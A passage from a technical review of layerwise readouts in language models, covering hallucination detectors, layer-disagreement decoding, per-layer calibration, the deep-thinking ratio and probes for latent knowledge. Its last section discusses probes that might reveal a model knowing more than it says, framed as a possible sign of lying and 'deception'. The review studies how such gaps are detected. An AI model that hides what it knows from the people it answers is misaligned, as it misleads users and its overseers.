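The results also don't show that agreement itself predicts a correct call. Subramani and colleagues started from the idea that a sudden change in the last few layers should lower trust in an answer. At some layers, correct calls did have slightly higher similarity to the output. But the learned weights showed no clear pattern across layers, and raw confidence was the most important input, two to three times as important as any single layer.

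### Agreement compared with uncertainty

The spread of a layer's predictions can also provide evidence about an answer, whether or not those predictions match the output. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses this spread to detect hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported by the source text. At each layer, it applies the logit lens separately to the hidden state and to the vectors that the attention module and the feed-forward network add to it. It keeps only the entropy of each resulting distribution, so a 32-layer model gives 96 numbers per answer. A small neural network learns to classify answers from these numbers.

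The detector's AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets. Each dataset had 10,000 examples, split evenly between correct and hallucinated answers. On average, the detector scored 0.121 higher than ICR Probe, an earlier detector that tracks how each layer updates the hidden state.

The experiment also tests agreement with the output. Yang and colleagues gave the same kind of classifier the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each layer's distribution and the final layer's. These are the AUROC values from their main comparison:

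| Dataset | Divergence from final layer | Entropy at each layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.762 | 0.914 | 0.916 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 0.854 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| HotpotQA | 0.893 | 0.943 | 0.942 |
| TriviaQA | 0.868 | 0.886 | 0.886 |

Divergence from the final layer predicts whether an answer is correct, but adding the divergences to a classifier that already uses the entropies improves AUROC by less than 0.001 on average. Divergence did worst on HaluEval, a collection of deliberately hallucinated answers. The intermediate layers had already converged on the final prediction for both correct and hallucinated answers, so an agreement score does little to distinguish them.

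It is harder to tell whether the layers add anything to final-layer confidence. Two measures that use only the output, perplexity (which is higher when the model finds a text less predictable) and average output entropy, scored between 0.53 and 0.75, well below the new detector. Both need no training and reduce the whole answer to a single number. But on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the most informative single layer of Llama-3-8B was its last, where the logit lens gives the model's own output distribution. The entropy there reached an AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.593 for average output entropy and 0.740 for ICR Probe.

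Against this stronger baseline, the gain from earlier layers is modest on TriviaQA. Using the hidden-state entropy at every layer raised Llama-3-8B's AUROC from 0.834 to 0.854, and adding the attention and feed-forward entropies raised it to 0.886. On HotpotQA, where questions require several facts, the same steps raised it from 0.864 to 0.912 and then to 0.943. The all-layer versions used a trained classifier and the single-layer one did not, but this probably matters little. AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the answers, so training a classifier on a single score can't improve it unless the relationship between the score and correctness changes direction somewhere.

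The gains look larger on the other datasets, but they may have little to do with how a model arrives at an answer. On SQuAD2.0, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions about a passage, the best single layer of Gemma-2-9B was the third of 42, with an AUROC of 0.749. On HaluEval, the second layer was best. The model has barely processed the question by then, so these scores probably reflect surface differences between the correct and incorrect answers, such as length or word choice. The models also process each scored answer as supplied text, so a wrong answer may not be one they would have given.

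Yang and colleagues' detectors averaged 0.907 when trained and tested on the same dataset and 0.848 when tested on a different one, so quirks of individual datasets can't fully explain their performance.

### Using disagreement to choose what to write

If disagreement between layers marks false statements, avoiding it during generation should make a model more truthful. Subbalakshmi and colleagues tested this with a decoder that intervenes when the next token is uncertain, meaning that at least one alternative has 30% or more of the top token's probability. The model then generates several continuations, and the decoder picks the one that best combines high probability with low disagreement. The version they used most penalizes disagreement more heavily in less probable continuations.

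They ran the decoder with Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, and also tried it with the penalty set to zero. Without the penalty, the decoder still compares whole continuations but doesn't use the layers, so this run shows how much of the improvement comes from drafting alternatives. The last row below uses fMLDS, which compares the middle layers with the final one.

| Decoder | Truthful (%) | Informative (%) | Product of the two (%) |
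|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 66.00 | 57.28 | 37.81 |
| Choice between continuations, no layer penalty | 76.25 | 55.40 | 42.24 |
| The same with an fMLDS penalty | 79.25 | 62.41 | 49.46 |

Truthfulness rose by 13.25 points, of which 10.25 came from choosing between continuations without using the layers. The layer penalty added only 3 points to truthfulness but 7 to informativeness, a strange result for a measure meant to detect falsehoods. The reply "I have no comment" also counts as truthful. Greedy decoding gave that reply 13.5% of the time, and both versions of the new decoder gave it more than 20%.

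The last two rows may not cover the same questions. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, and the refusal rate of 23.26% without the layer penalty corresponds to 190 of them, but no whole number of answers out of 817 comes to 79.25%. The comparison suggests that the layer penalty helped Llama-3.1-8B, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

Results on other models are mixed. With the fMLDS penalty, the product of truthfulness and informativeness rose from 49.90% to 52.92% for Mistral-7B and from 42.55% to 44.75% for Qwen2.5-7B. It fell from 42.69% to 39.24% for Qwen2.5-14B and fell slightly for Qwen2.5-32B. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 70.61% to 71.82%, or 16 more correct answers out of 1,319. The baseline in these comparisons is greedy decoding, so they don't separate the effect of the layers from the effect of drafting alternatives.

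Subbalakshmi and colleagues also report that their scores separate correct answers from hallucinated ones on TruthfulQA with $p < 10^{-24}$. However, they tested the combined score, which includes the log probability of the answer, so the result could be equally strong even if agreement across layers contributed nothing.

### The best-calibrated layer

Several of these results depend on the layer examined. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this across eight model families and more than 100 languages, mostly with multiple-choice questions. It records the probability each layer assigns to the model's final answer, a graded measure of agreement, and then calculates each layer's expected calibration error (ECE) using the correctness of that final answer.

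In English, calibration improved steadily with depth and was best at the final layer. In most other languages, it was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3 and layer 26 of 32 in Aya, a multilingual model. At the final layer, LLaMA3's expected calibration error was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in other languages. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training focused on English adapts the last layers to English output and distorts the model's confidence in other languages.

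These findings are good evidence that the final layer is not always the best calibrated, but they don't show that earlier layers are better at separating right answers from wrong ones. As with the tool calls, a confidence score can be well calibrated without helping to find mistakes. Rescaling the final layer's confidences might also lower the ECE just as much.

Temperature scaling is a standard correction of this kind. It divides the logits by a number fitted on labelled examples, which spreads out or sharpens the final distribution without using any other layer. Zhou and colleagues found that combining it with an average over well-calibrated layers improved calibration further. The comparison should be with a final layer that has received the same correction for each language, to isolate what the other layers contribute. Although they call their layer-averaging method training-free, it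 also needs labelled examples, because finding the layers with low ECE requires knowing which answers are right.

Improving calibration alone can achieve little, as LLaMA3's results in Chinese show. The model answered 23.1% of the questions correctly, about what guessing among four options would give. Its final-layer AUROC was 50.6% and its ECE was 41.9%. Lowering its confidence could greatly reduce the ECE, but an evaluator would still have almost no idea which answers to trust.

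### Confident errors in the upper layers

Intermediate layers would be most useful when the final confidence is misleading, for example when a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) created such cases in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* by changing the style of news articles. They asked LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether each article was real or fake, and used the logit lens to track accuracy and confidence across layers.

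On the original articles, the answer emerged at around layer 22 of the 32-layer models. Confidence then briefly rose too high before the last layers lowered it. On LUN, one of three fake-news datasets, LLaMA-3-8B finished with 86.9% accuracy and an ECE of only 0.016. As with English questions in the multilingual study, the final layer corrected a problem in the layers just before it.

The attack rewrote fake stories in the style of CNN or *The New York Times* and real ones in the style of *The Sun* or the *National Enquirer*. Averaged over four versions of the attack, accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level, and ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35. Under the strongest version, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on LUN was 37.1%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

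On LUN, accuracy under attack stayed at or below chance from the layer where the answer formed onward, while confidence remained near 0.95. Accuracy was not high in the upper layers before dropping at the end, as it would have been if the last few layers had usually overridden a correct answer. Singh and colleagues did not test whether agreement predicts correctness, but their curves suggest that agreement would have been high on many of these errors. If so, internal consistency measured only over the upper layers would have been misleading, as the final-layer confidence was.

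The type of rewriting made a large difference. Objective or neutral rewrites changed ECE by between −0.026 and 0.100 across the nine combinations of model and dataset, while sensational or emotional ones raised it by 0.216 to 0.404. GPT-3.5 produced all of these rewrites, so the pattern may partly reflect how it writes sensational prose. The emotional rewrites may also be so unlike ordinary news that they would disrupt any task. Singh and colleagues propose checking this by having the models classify the same rewritten articles by topic.

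## Why can late agreement go with better reasoning?

Xie and colleagues found that answers were more often right when more of a model's layers agreed with them, which makes late agreement a warning sign. Chen and colleagues later reported an apparently opposite result for reasoning models: responses were more often right when they had a higher deep-thinking ratio, the share of tokens that settle late. The two scores measure different things, so both findings could hold. How to interpret the apparent conflict depends largely on how strong the newer result is and what makes a response's deep-thinking ratio high.

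### Correlations in 32 settings

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants. Six were GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning levels, set in the system prompt. The others were Qwen3-30B-Thinking and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) of 2024 and 2025, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) of 2025, and GPQA-Diamond. Each model wrote 25 responses per question, with an instruction to reason step by step but none about how long to think.

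For each of the 32 combinations of eight variants and four benchmarks, Chen and colleagues sorted the responses into five equal groups by deep-thinking ratio, found each group's accuracy, and calculated the Pearson correlation between ratio and accuracy across the groups. This correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely points follow a straight line. They repeated the procedure with scores that use only the output. The best of these, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token distributions are from giving every token the same probability.

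| Score | Mean correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 |
| Self-certainty | 0.605 |
| Negative token count (shorter is better) | 0.594 |
| Negative entropy | 0.571 |
| Average log probability | 0.527 |
| Negative perplexity | 0.219 |

The ratio's correlation was negative in only two settings, both on AIME 2024: −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium and −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

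The ratio did better than self-certainty in 20 of the 32 settings, but nearly all of the difference in their mean correlations comes from two settings where self-certainty failed badly. On GPQA, the Llama model's correlations were 0.885 for the ratio and −0.532 for self-certainty. On HMMT, GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning effort had correlations of 0.689 and −0.489. Without these two settings, the means are 0.681 for the ratio and 0.680 for self-certainty.

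Response length is an even more serious competing predictor of accuracy. Shorter responses were more accurate in 29 of the 32 settings, and the three exceptions all involved GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort. Across the other seven variants, the negative token count has a mean correlation with accuracy of about 0.75, compared with 0.68 for the deep-thinking ratio. Chen and colleagues dismiss the negative count as a statistical adjustment made after the fact. That is a fair objection to using it to measure effort, but length still predicts which responses are right.

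### What five groups can hide

Averaging over a group removes most of the variation between individual responses. Suppose five equal-sized groups have accuracies of 60%, 61%, 62%, 63% and 64%, at evenly spaced ratios. The correlation across the groups is exactly 1, but if the score differs only between groups, its AUROC for single responses is 0.517, barely better than guessing.

With only five points, a large correlation can also easily arise by chance. By the usual test, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and 12 of the 32 correlations do.

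The spacing of the groups also affects the correlation, as two of the baselines show. Perplexity falls as average log probability rises, so negative perplexity and log probability rank responses in the same order and produce the same five groups with the same accuracies. Yet for GPT-OSS-20B at medium on AIME 2025, the correlation was −0.677 for negative perplexity and 0.616 for log probability. Unless there was a calculation error, the difference must come from the groups' horizontal positions, which a few responses with extreme perplexity could shift a lot.

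*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (Meng, Xie and Chen, 2026) provides the closest independent test. It uses the logit lens to find the first of several evenly spaced layers at which a token's distribution has an entropy of 0.25 nats or less, then averages this depth over the whole response. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, wrote 16 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and accuracy rose from 17% in the group of solutions with the lowest average depth to 41% in the group with the highest. Depth only weakly predicted whether a single solution was correct, with an AUROC of about 0.6 and a rank correlation of about 0.15. Meng and colleagues call this near chance and attribute its statistical significance to the large number of solutions.

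Their result is consistent with the findings on the deep-thinking ratio, but their score doesn't measure agreement with the output. If a token's final distribution has more than 0.25 nats of entropy, the token never meets the threshold and counts as settling at the last layer. A high score can therefore mean that the model's final predictions were uncertain, even if earlier layers already agreed with them.

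Even a weak signal can be useful if it adds to what the output already provides. Meng and colleagues chose one of 16 solutions by likelihood, by depth, and by a combination of the two:

| Selection by | MATH (%) | DeepMind mathematics (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 68.4 | 46.5 | 34.3 |
| Depth | 63.2 | 41.4 | 32.8 |
| Both | 71.6 | 54.8 | 36.2 |

Used alone, depth does worse than likelihood, but combining the two does better than likelihood alone. The experiments on internal consistency did not include such a test. The gain of 8.3 points on the DeepMind problems is well above the sampling error of about 2 points that Meng and colleagues estimate for a 500-question test. However, likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so it favours short solutions and may be an easy baseline to beat.

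The groups can also contain different questions. Chen and colleagues don't specify whether they sorted each question's 25 responses separately. If they pooled all the responses, easy questions could fill the upper groups and produce a correlation even if the ratio were useless for comparing responses to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives an idea of how large this effect can be in models that run the same layers several times. A probe on hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.683, but token probabilities and simple features of the question, such as its length, reached 0.681. On 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe reached 0.740, so question difficulty did not explain all of its success.

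### Choosing which responses to finish

Selecting among responses to the same question keeps difficulty constant. Chen and colleagues' method, Think@n, starts 48 responses to a question, ranks them by the deep-thinking ratio of their first 50 tokens, finishes only the top half, and takes the most common answer among those. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of Think@n, a vote among all 48 responses, and two other ways of choosing half of them.

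| Model and benchmark | All 48 | Shortest half | Highest self-certainty | Highest deep-thinking ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B medium, AIME 2025 | 92.7 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B medium, AIME 2024 | 92.7 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 93.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B medium, HMMT 2025 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B medium, GPQA-Diamond | 73.8 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
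| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GPQA-Diamond | 67.8 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 69.7 |

Think@n equals or beats the full vote in all eight rows while generating about half as many tokens. Self-certainty beats Think@n in one row, GPQA with GPT-OSS-120B, by 76.0% to 74.7%.

The accuracy gains are small for tests of this size. Each mathematics benchmark has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points, and no gain over the full vote on these benchmarks exceeds one question. Finishing half of the responses would save about half the tokens however they were chosen. The main comparison doesn't include a vote among 24 random responses, which would show how much accuracy the selection adds for a similar number of tokens.

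The choice of 50 tokens came from a test on AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B:

| Tokens used for the ratio | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 94.7 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 94.0 |

The first fifty tokens did as well as the whole response, though they make up less than 1% of an average response of 6,400 tokens. This saves computation, but it is strange for a measure of effort, because a model has barely begun to solve a competition problem by then. At a ratio of 15%, the opening would contain seven or eight deep-thinking tokens, and differences of two or three between responses could easily arise by chance. Perhaps the opening reflects the approach the model has chosen. It is also possible that the vote contributes most of the accuracy and the selection adds little, since the whole range from 92.0% to 94.7% is less than one question.

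The baseline is also uncertain. The full vote scored 90.0% in this test but 92.7% in the main comparison, with what appears to be the same model, benchmark and number of responses. That 2.7-point gap is larger than Think@n's 2.0-point lead in the main comparison.

### More reasoning, lower ratio

Chen and colleagues found that a higher deep-thinking ratio goes with correct answers within a reasoning level of GPT-OSS-120B, but with lower accuracy when levels are compared. The levels use the same weights and differ only in the system prompt. On AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, higher levels were more accurate but had lower ratios, so choosing the level with the highest ratio would mean choosing the least accurate one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the ratio may not be directly comparable across models or modes.

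Internal consistency shows a similar reversal. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy but lowered agreement between the intermediate layers and the final output. Neither score is reliable for comparing different ways of running a model.

Chen and colleagues suggest that higher reasoning levels move computation from depth to length, so that the model writes more tokens and revises each one less in its late layers. They add that a longer response increases the ratio's denominator. But a longer response has a lower ratio only if the extra tokens settle late less often than the rest. A response with 150 late-settling tokens out of 1,000 has a ratio of 0.15, and so does one with 750 out of 5,000.

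There is behavioural evidence that written steps can make up for limited depth. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answered MATH problems with and without written reasoning. Accuracy without it fell from 45.5% on problems with one equation to 15.4% on those with seven or more, but stayed between 82% and 88% with it. This fits the explanation but doesn't test it, because the comparison doesn't measure how late each token settles.

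*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for another score, which rises when the hidden state changes more from step to step. Turning on thinking mode in Qwen3-4B improved its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond and nearly tripled its output length, but the score fell back to the level of the base model. The paper suggests that the longer responses mix active reasoning with recalling facts and comparing options. This is also an interpretation, but it supports the idea that averaging over a long response can hide the tokens that matter.

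### Which tokens settle late

The depth fraction $\rho$ sets where the late layers begin, so Chen and colleagues' claim that a lower $\rho$ reduces the ratio contradicts their definition. This is probably a wording error, because they later call values of 0.9 and 0.95 overly restrictive. It doesn't affect the main results, which all use 0.85, and the trend with accuracy was positive at every value of $\rho$ they tried.

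A more serious doubt is whether the deep-thinking label identifies a distinctive set of tokens. Yauw and colleagues applied it to three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, using 200 problems each in mathematics, code, logic and common sense. Between 46% and 76% of the generated tokens qualified as deep, compared with 13.9% and 19.0% in the two sample responses that Chen and colleagues print. Part of the gap probably comes from Yauw and colleagues' stricter settling rule. They also apply the model's final normalisation before the unembedding, which Chen and colleagues' formula omits, and they use different models and questions.

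Yauw and colleagues report that spacing, punctuation and function words such as "the" dominate the deep tokens. Function words and punctuation are common in almost any text, so they would dominate any list that covers half the tokens. The report therefore may not contradict Chen and colleagues' example from GPT-OSS-120B, in which words such as "and" and "is" settle early. We would need the share of each type that settles late to tell whether these tokens do so unusually often.

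As a remedy, Yauw and colleagues keep only the deep tokens whose last hidden states are unusually informative about the correct answer. Tokens with such informative states make up 1% to 3% of the text, and on average 82% of them are deep. This overlap suggests that the tokens relevant to reasoning lie within the deep ones, but the evidence is weaker than Yauw and colleagues claim in calling it decisive, because 46% to 76% of randomly sampled tokens would also be deep. Their tests of correctness concern the informative tokens rather than the deep-thinking ratio, so they neither confirm nor refute the ratio's correlation with accuracy.

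Tokens may also settle late because they are rare. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that rare tokens converged later than common ones in five small Pythia models, with both the logit lens and the tuned lens. If the same holds for reasoning models, a response full of symbols and technical terms could have a high ratio because of its vocabulary. Correct solutions may well use more of these terms, in which case the ratio would reflect style as much as effort.

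### Can both findings be right?

Neither Xie and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues computed both scores for the same responses, so most explanations of the conflict remain inference.

One difference is that internal consistency uses only the answer token, while the deep-thinking ratio uses every token in the response. In a 5,000-token response, the answer token can change the ratio by at most 0.0002. A good response could therefore contain many late-settling tokens in its derivation and still end with an answer on which the layers agree. Chen and colleagues' GPT-OSS-120B example shows a hint of this pattern, though a single response can't test the idea. The answer "13" settled late when it first appeared, but settled in earlier layers when the model repeated it.

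The scores also differ in whether they compare top answers or whole distributions. A token can therefore have perfect internal consistency and still settle at the last layer, as question B did in the six-layer example. How often this happens in real responses is unknown. Measuring late settling on the same responses with Hu's top-token rule would help answer this.

Chen and colleagues also tested other distance measures on GPT-OSS-120B at medium. Kullback–Leibler divergence reversed the sign of the correlation on AIME 2025 and reduced the correlation on HMMT from 0.895 to 0.409. Cosine distance between hidden states gave correlations of 0.633 on AIME 2025 and 0.172 on HMMT. These results show that the choice of distance measure can change the direction of the finding, but they don't isolate the effect of that choice because the threshold stayed the same across measures.

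The type of task may also matter. Xie and colleagues used true-or-false questions, while three of Chen and colleagues' four benchmarks consist of competition mathematics that calls for long solutions. Existing results rule out the simplest versions of this explanation. GPQA has fixed options, and the ratio's correlation there was positive for all eight variants, so having fixed options doesn't reverse the result. Meng and colleagues found a similar trend in a base model, so the trend doesn't require reinforcement learning for reasoning. But responses on GPQA still contain a lot of written reasoning, and the score covers all of it. No one has varied the task while keeping the score and model fixed.

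The most plausible explanation is that wrong responses contain more filler, since they were usually longer. Long responses tend to include restatements and abandoned attempts, and repeated text is easy to predict, so it probably settles early. Suppose a correct solution has 400 late-settling tokens out of 2,000, a ratio of 0.20. A wrong solution also has 400 in its first 2,000 tokens, but then adds 3,000 tokens of repetition, of which 5% settle late. Its ratio is only 0.11 (550 out of 5,000), even though it has more late-settling tokens.

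Length can be a strong predictor of correctness. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), it separated right from wrong responses to MATH problems with AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models, some of which had no reasoning training. But the paper calls length the least portable signal it measured, so a score that depended mainly on length might fail on a new set of questions.

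Two results suggest that the deep-thinking ratio isn't only a proxy for brevity. With GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort, longer responses were more accurate on three of the four benchmarks, yet the ratio still correlated positively with accuracy on all four. Think@n scores each response on its first 50 tokens, so later filler can't affect the ranking, and it beat a vote among the shortest half of responses in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other. Those first tokens may still help predict a response's length, and Chen and colleagues do not control for that.

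*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) describes a way to control for response length. It samples 16 responses to each question and subtracts the question's averages from each response's score and log length. It then fits one line that predicts the adjusted score from the adjusted length and computes the AUROC of the residuals. Applying this control to the deep-thinking ratio, and measuring internal consistency at the final answer of the same responses, would test the filler explanation and show whether the two scores really conflict.

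## Does disagreement show that a model knows more than it says?

A mismatch between a readout and the output can be a sign that the answer is wrong. When a probe on the hidden states gives the right answer and the model gives a wrong one, some researchers also conclude that the model knew the answer but did not express it. If they are right, better methods might recover correct answers from models that now give wrong ones. Safety researchers are interested in this gap because it could also be a sign of lying.

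### A truth probe without labels

An early version of the claim came from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It works as follows:

1. They turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No", and record the hidden state for each.
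2. They subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and do the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect which word the text ends with.
3. They train a linear probe to give the two statements probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, by minimising the average over all questions of

$$\big(p^+ - (1-p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25. The probe is trained without being given the correct answers.

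CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs after a correction that made them choose each answer equally often. Burns and colleagues left a sixth model out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets. Much of the lead comes from T5, where CCS was 12.7 points ahead. Its average lead on the other four models was under 2 points.

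A second test is more relevant to unexpressed knowledge. Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before each new one to get the models to continue the pattern. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on its hidden states rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The false examples had little effect on most of the other models, so this result depends mainly on UnifiedQA.

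The CCS loss doesn't refer to truth, so any feature that reverses between the two statements can satisfy it. For example, if each question came with a character's opinion, the probe could learn whether the character would agree with the statement. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes more generally that the most prominent feature left after the "Yes"/"No" correction isn't necessarily knowledge. CCS also doesn't identify which of its two groups is the true one. Burns and colleagues scored it under both labellings and kept the better result, so it could never score below 50%.

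### A definition of hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the claim a definition that experiments can test. They treat knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above plausible wrong ones. For a question $q$ and a scoring function $S$,

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\{S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\}$$

where $\Omega$ contains every pairing of a right answer $a$ with a wrong answer $\tilde a$. The full score, $K$, averages this over paraphrases of the question. It resembles an AUROC, but it only compares answers to the same question, so it can't benefit from some questions being easier than others.

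External scoring functions use only the model's token probabilities, while internal ones can use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function $T$ beats every external function in the set $E$:

$$\bar K(T) > \max_{S\in E}\bar K(S) + \Delta$$

The bars denote averages over the facts, and $\Delta$ is a margin that rules out insignificant differences.

In one example, Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Both "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" count as correct answers.

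| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Adjusted for length | Probability of "correct" when asked to check it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
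| **Pairs in the right order** | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe puts all eight pairs in the right order, so $K$ is 1, which Gekhman and colleagues call perfect knowledge. But it scores "Volvo Buses" at only 0.465 and "Volvo" at 0.080, so a cut-off of 0.5 would reject both right answers. A $K$ of 1 therefore means that the probe ranks the candidates correctly, even if it scores all of them as probably wrong.

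### Answers that models rank but never write

The full experiment tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product manufacturers, musicians' record labels and book authors. These subjects have so many possible answers that guessing rarely works. Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers per question. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, graded the answers against a reference answer, and the researchers added that reference to the candidates if the tested model had never produced it.

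The probe beat all three external scores in all 12 combinations of model and subject. In relative terms, its average $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best external score (57% higher for Gemma and 14% higher for Llama). The best external score was always P(True), the probability that the model gives to "correct" when asked to check an answer. So the models could check answers better than they could produce them.

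The definition requires a comparison with every external function, but the experiment included only three. None of these was trained, while the probe was trained on 2,000 questions. A classifier trained on the same questions to combine the three scores might have closed part of the gap. The experiment also used only one wording per question to save computation, although Faghih and colleagues found that answers can change considerably with the wording.

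On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Most strikingly, on 9% of the questions (7.2% by a stricter count), the model never produced the right answer, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong candidate. This is unlikely to be luck, because a typical question about a spouse had around 200 wrong candidates, judging by the number of answers that Qwen marked.

The practical benefit was smaller. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%, while choosing by generation probability gave 22.3%. The probe would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates. Gemma had the largest gap in $K$ but gained the least from the probe, going from 22.7% to 23.7%. Llama had the smallest gap and went from 22.1% to 25.4%. A model can therefore have a lot of hidden knowledge by this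 definition without a probe being able to recover many more right answers.

### Detecting an error and still going wrong

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) studied errors in the model's context instead of facts. They gave the model conversations containing arithmetic problems of two to four steps, with an earlier step already answered. This answer was right in the clean version and wrong in the corrupted version, where it had one of five types of error, such as being one too high, ten times too large or in the wrong unit. They then tested whether a probe could tell the two versions apart.

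The probe did so with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five Qwen and Llama variants tested, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The best output-based measure of uncertainty reached only 0.57 to 0.69, and the models almost never expressed doubt in words. However, the same probe could not predict which errors would make the final answer wrong, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. Goel and colleagues describe this pattern as knowing but not saying.

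The second result is based on few failures. The published percentages are consistent with 86 problems per condition, and Qwen3-4B solved about 25 of them with a clean context, so the corruption can have spoiled at most about 25 correct answers. A modest ability to predict failure could go unnoticed in a sample that small, although the scores for all five variants were close to chance.

Two of the five variants were the same model, Qwen3-4B, with its thinking mode off and on. The probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.99 in both. Accuracy on corrupted problems fell from 27.9% to 1.2% with thinking on, which Goel and colleagues interpret as a wider gap. But accuracy on clean problems also fell, from 29.1% to 12.8%, and the responses to corrupted problems averaged only 89.5 tokens. Extended reasoning normally improves arithmetic, so something probably went wrong with this condition, such as a length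 limit that cut the reasoning short. The test is therefore weak evidence on whether longer reasoning would close the gap.

### Confabulation, "deception" and heterogeneity

One reason for caution comes from *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), which compared probes with queries. A query takes the model's own probabilities for the possible answers. One question was "Is Sting a police officer?" Sting is a singer who was in a band called The Police. The query favoured "yes", while the probe favoured "no".

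The interpretation of such a case depends on how confident each method is. Suppose the correct answer is "no" and the query gives "yes" a probability of 0.95. If the probe gives "no" a probability of 0.55, Liu and colleagues call the case confabulation, because the query is confidently wrong about something on which the probe is unsure. If the probe instead gives "no" 0.95, it is confidently right while the query is confidently wrong. They call this "deception", in quotation marks, to match earlier work, and do not claim that the model intends anything.

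Their third category, heterogeneity, describes a dataset more than a single answer. The probe may do better on some questions and the query on others. For example, the probe might be more accurate about people's jobs and the query about geography. The probe would then be more accurate overall if the dataset had more questions about jobs.

Liu and colleagues tested two very old models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on BoolQ, science exam questions (SciQ) and a set of true and false claims (CREAK). Probes were more accurate than queries in every case, by under 1 point to over 20. But on BoolQ and SciQ, the two methods rarely contradicted each other with confidence, and on BoolQ the query was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse.

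Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain questions. Suppose a model has little information about 100 questions. Querying it gives answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 50 are right, while a probe gives answers with a confidence of 0.55, of which 55 are right. The probe is much better calibrated and slightly more accurate, but it would be odd to say that it had uncovered knowledge of the answers.

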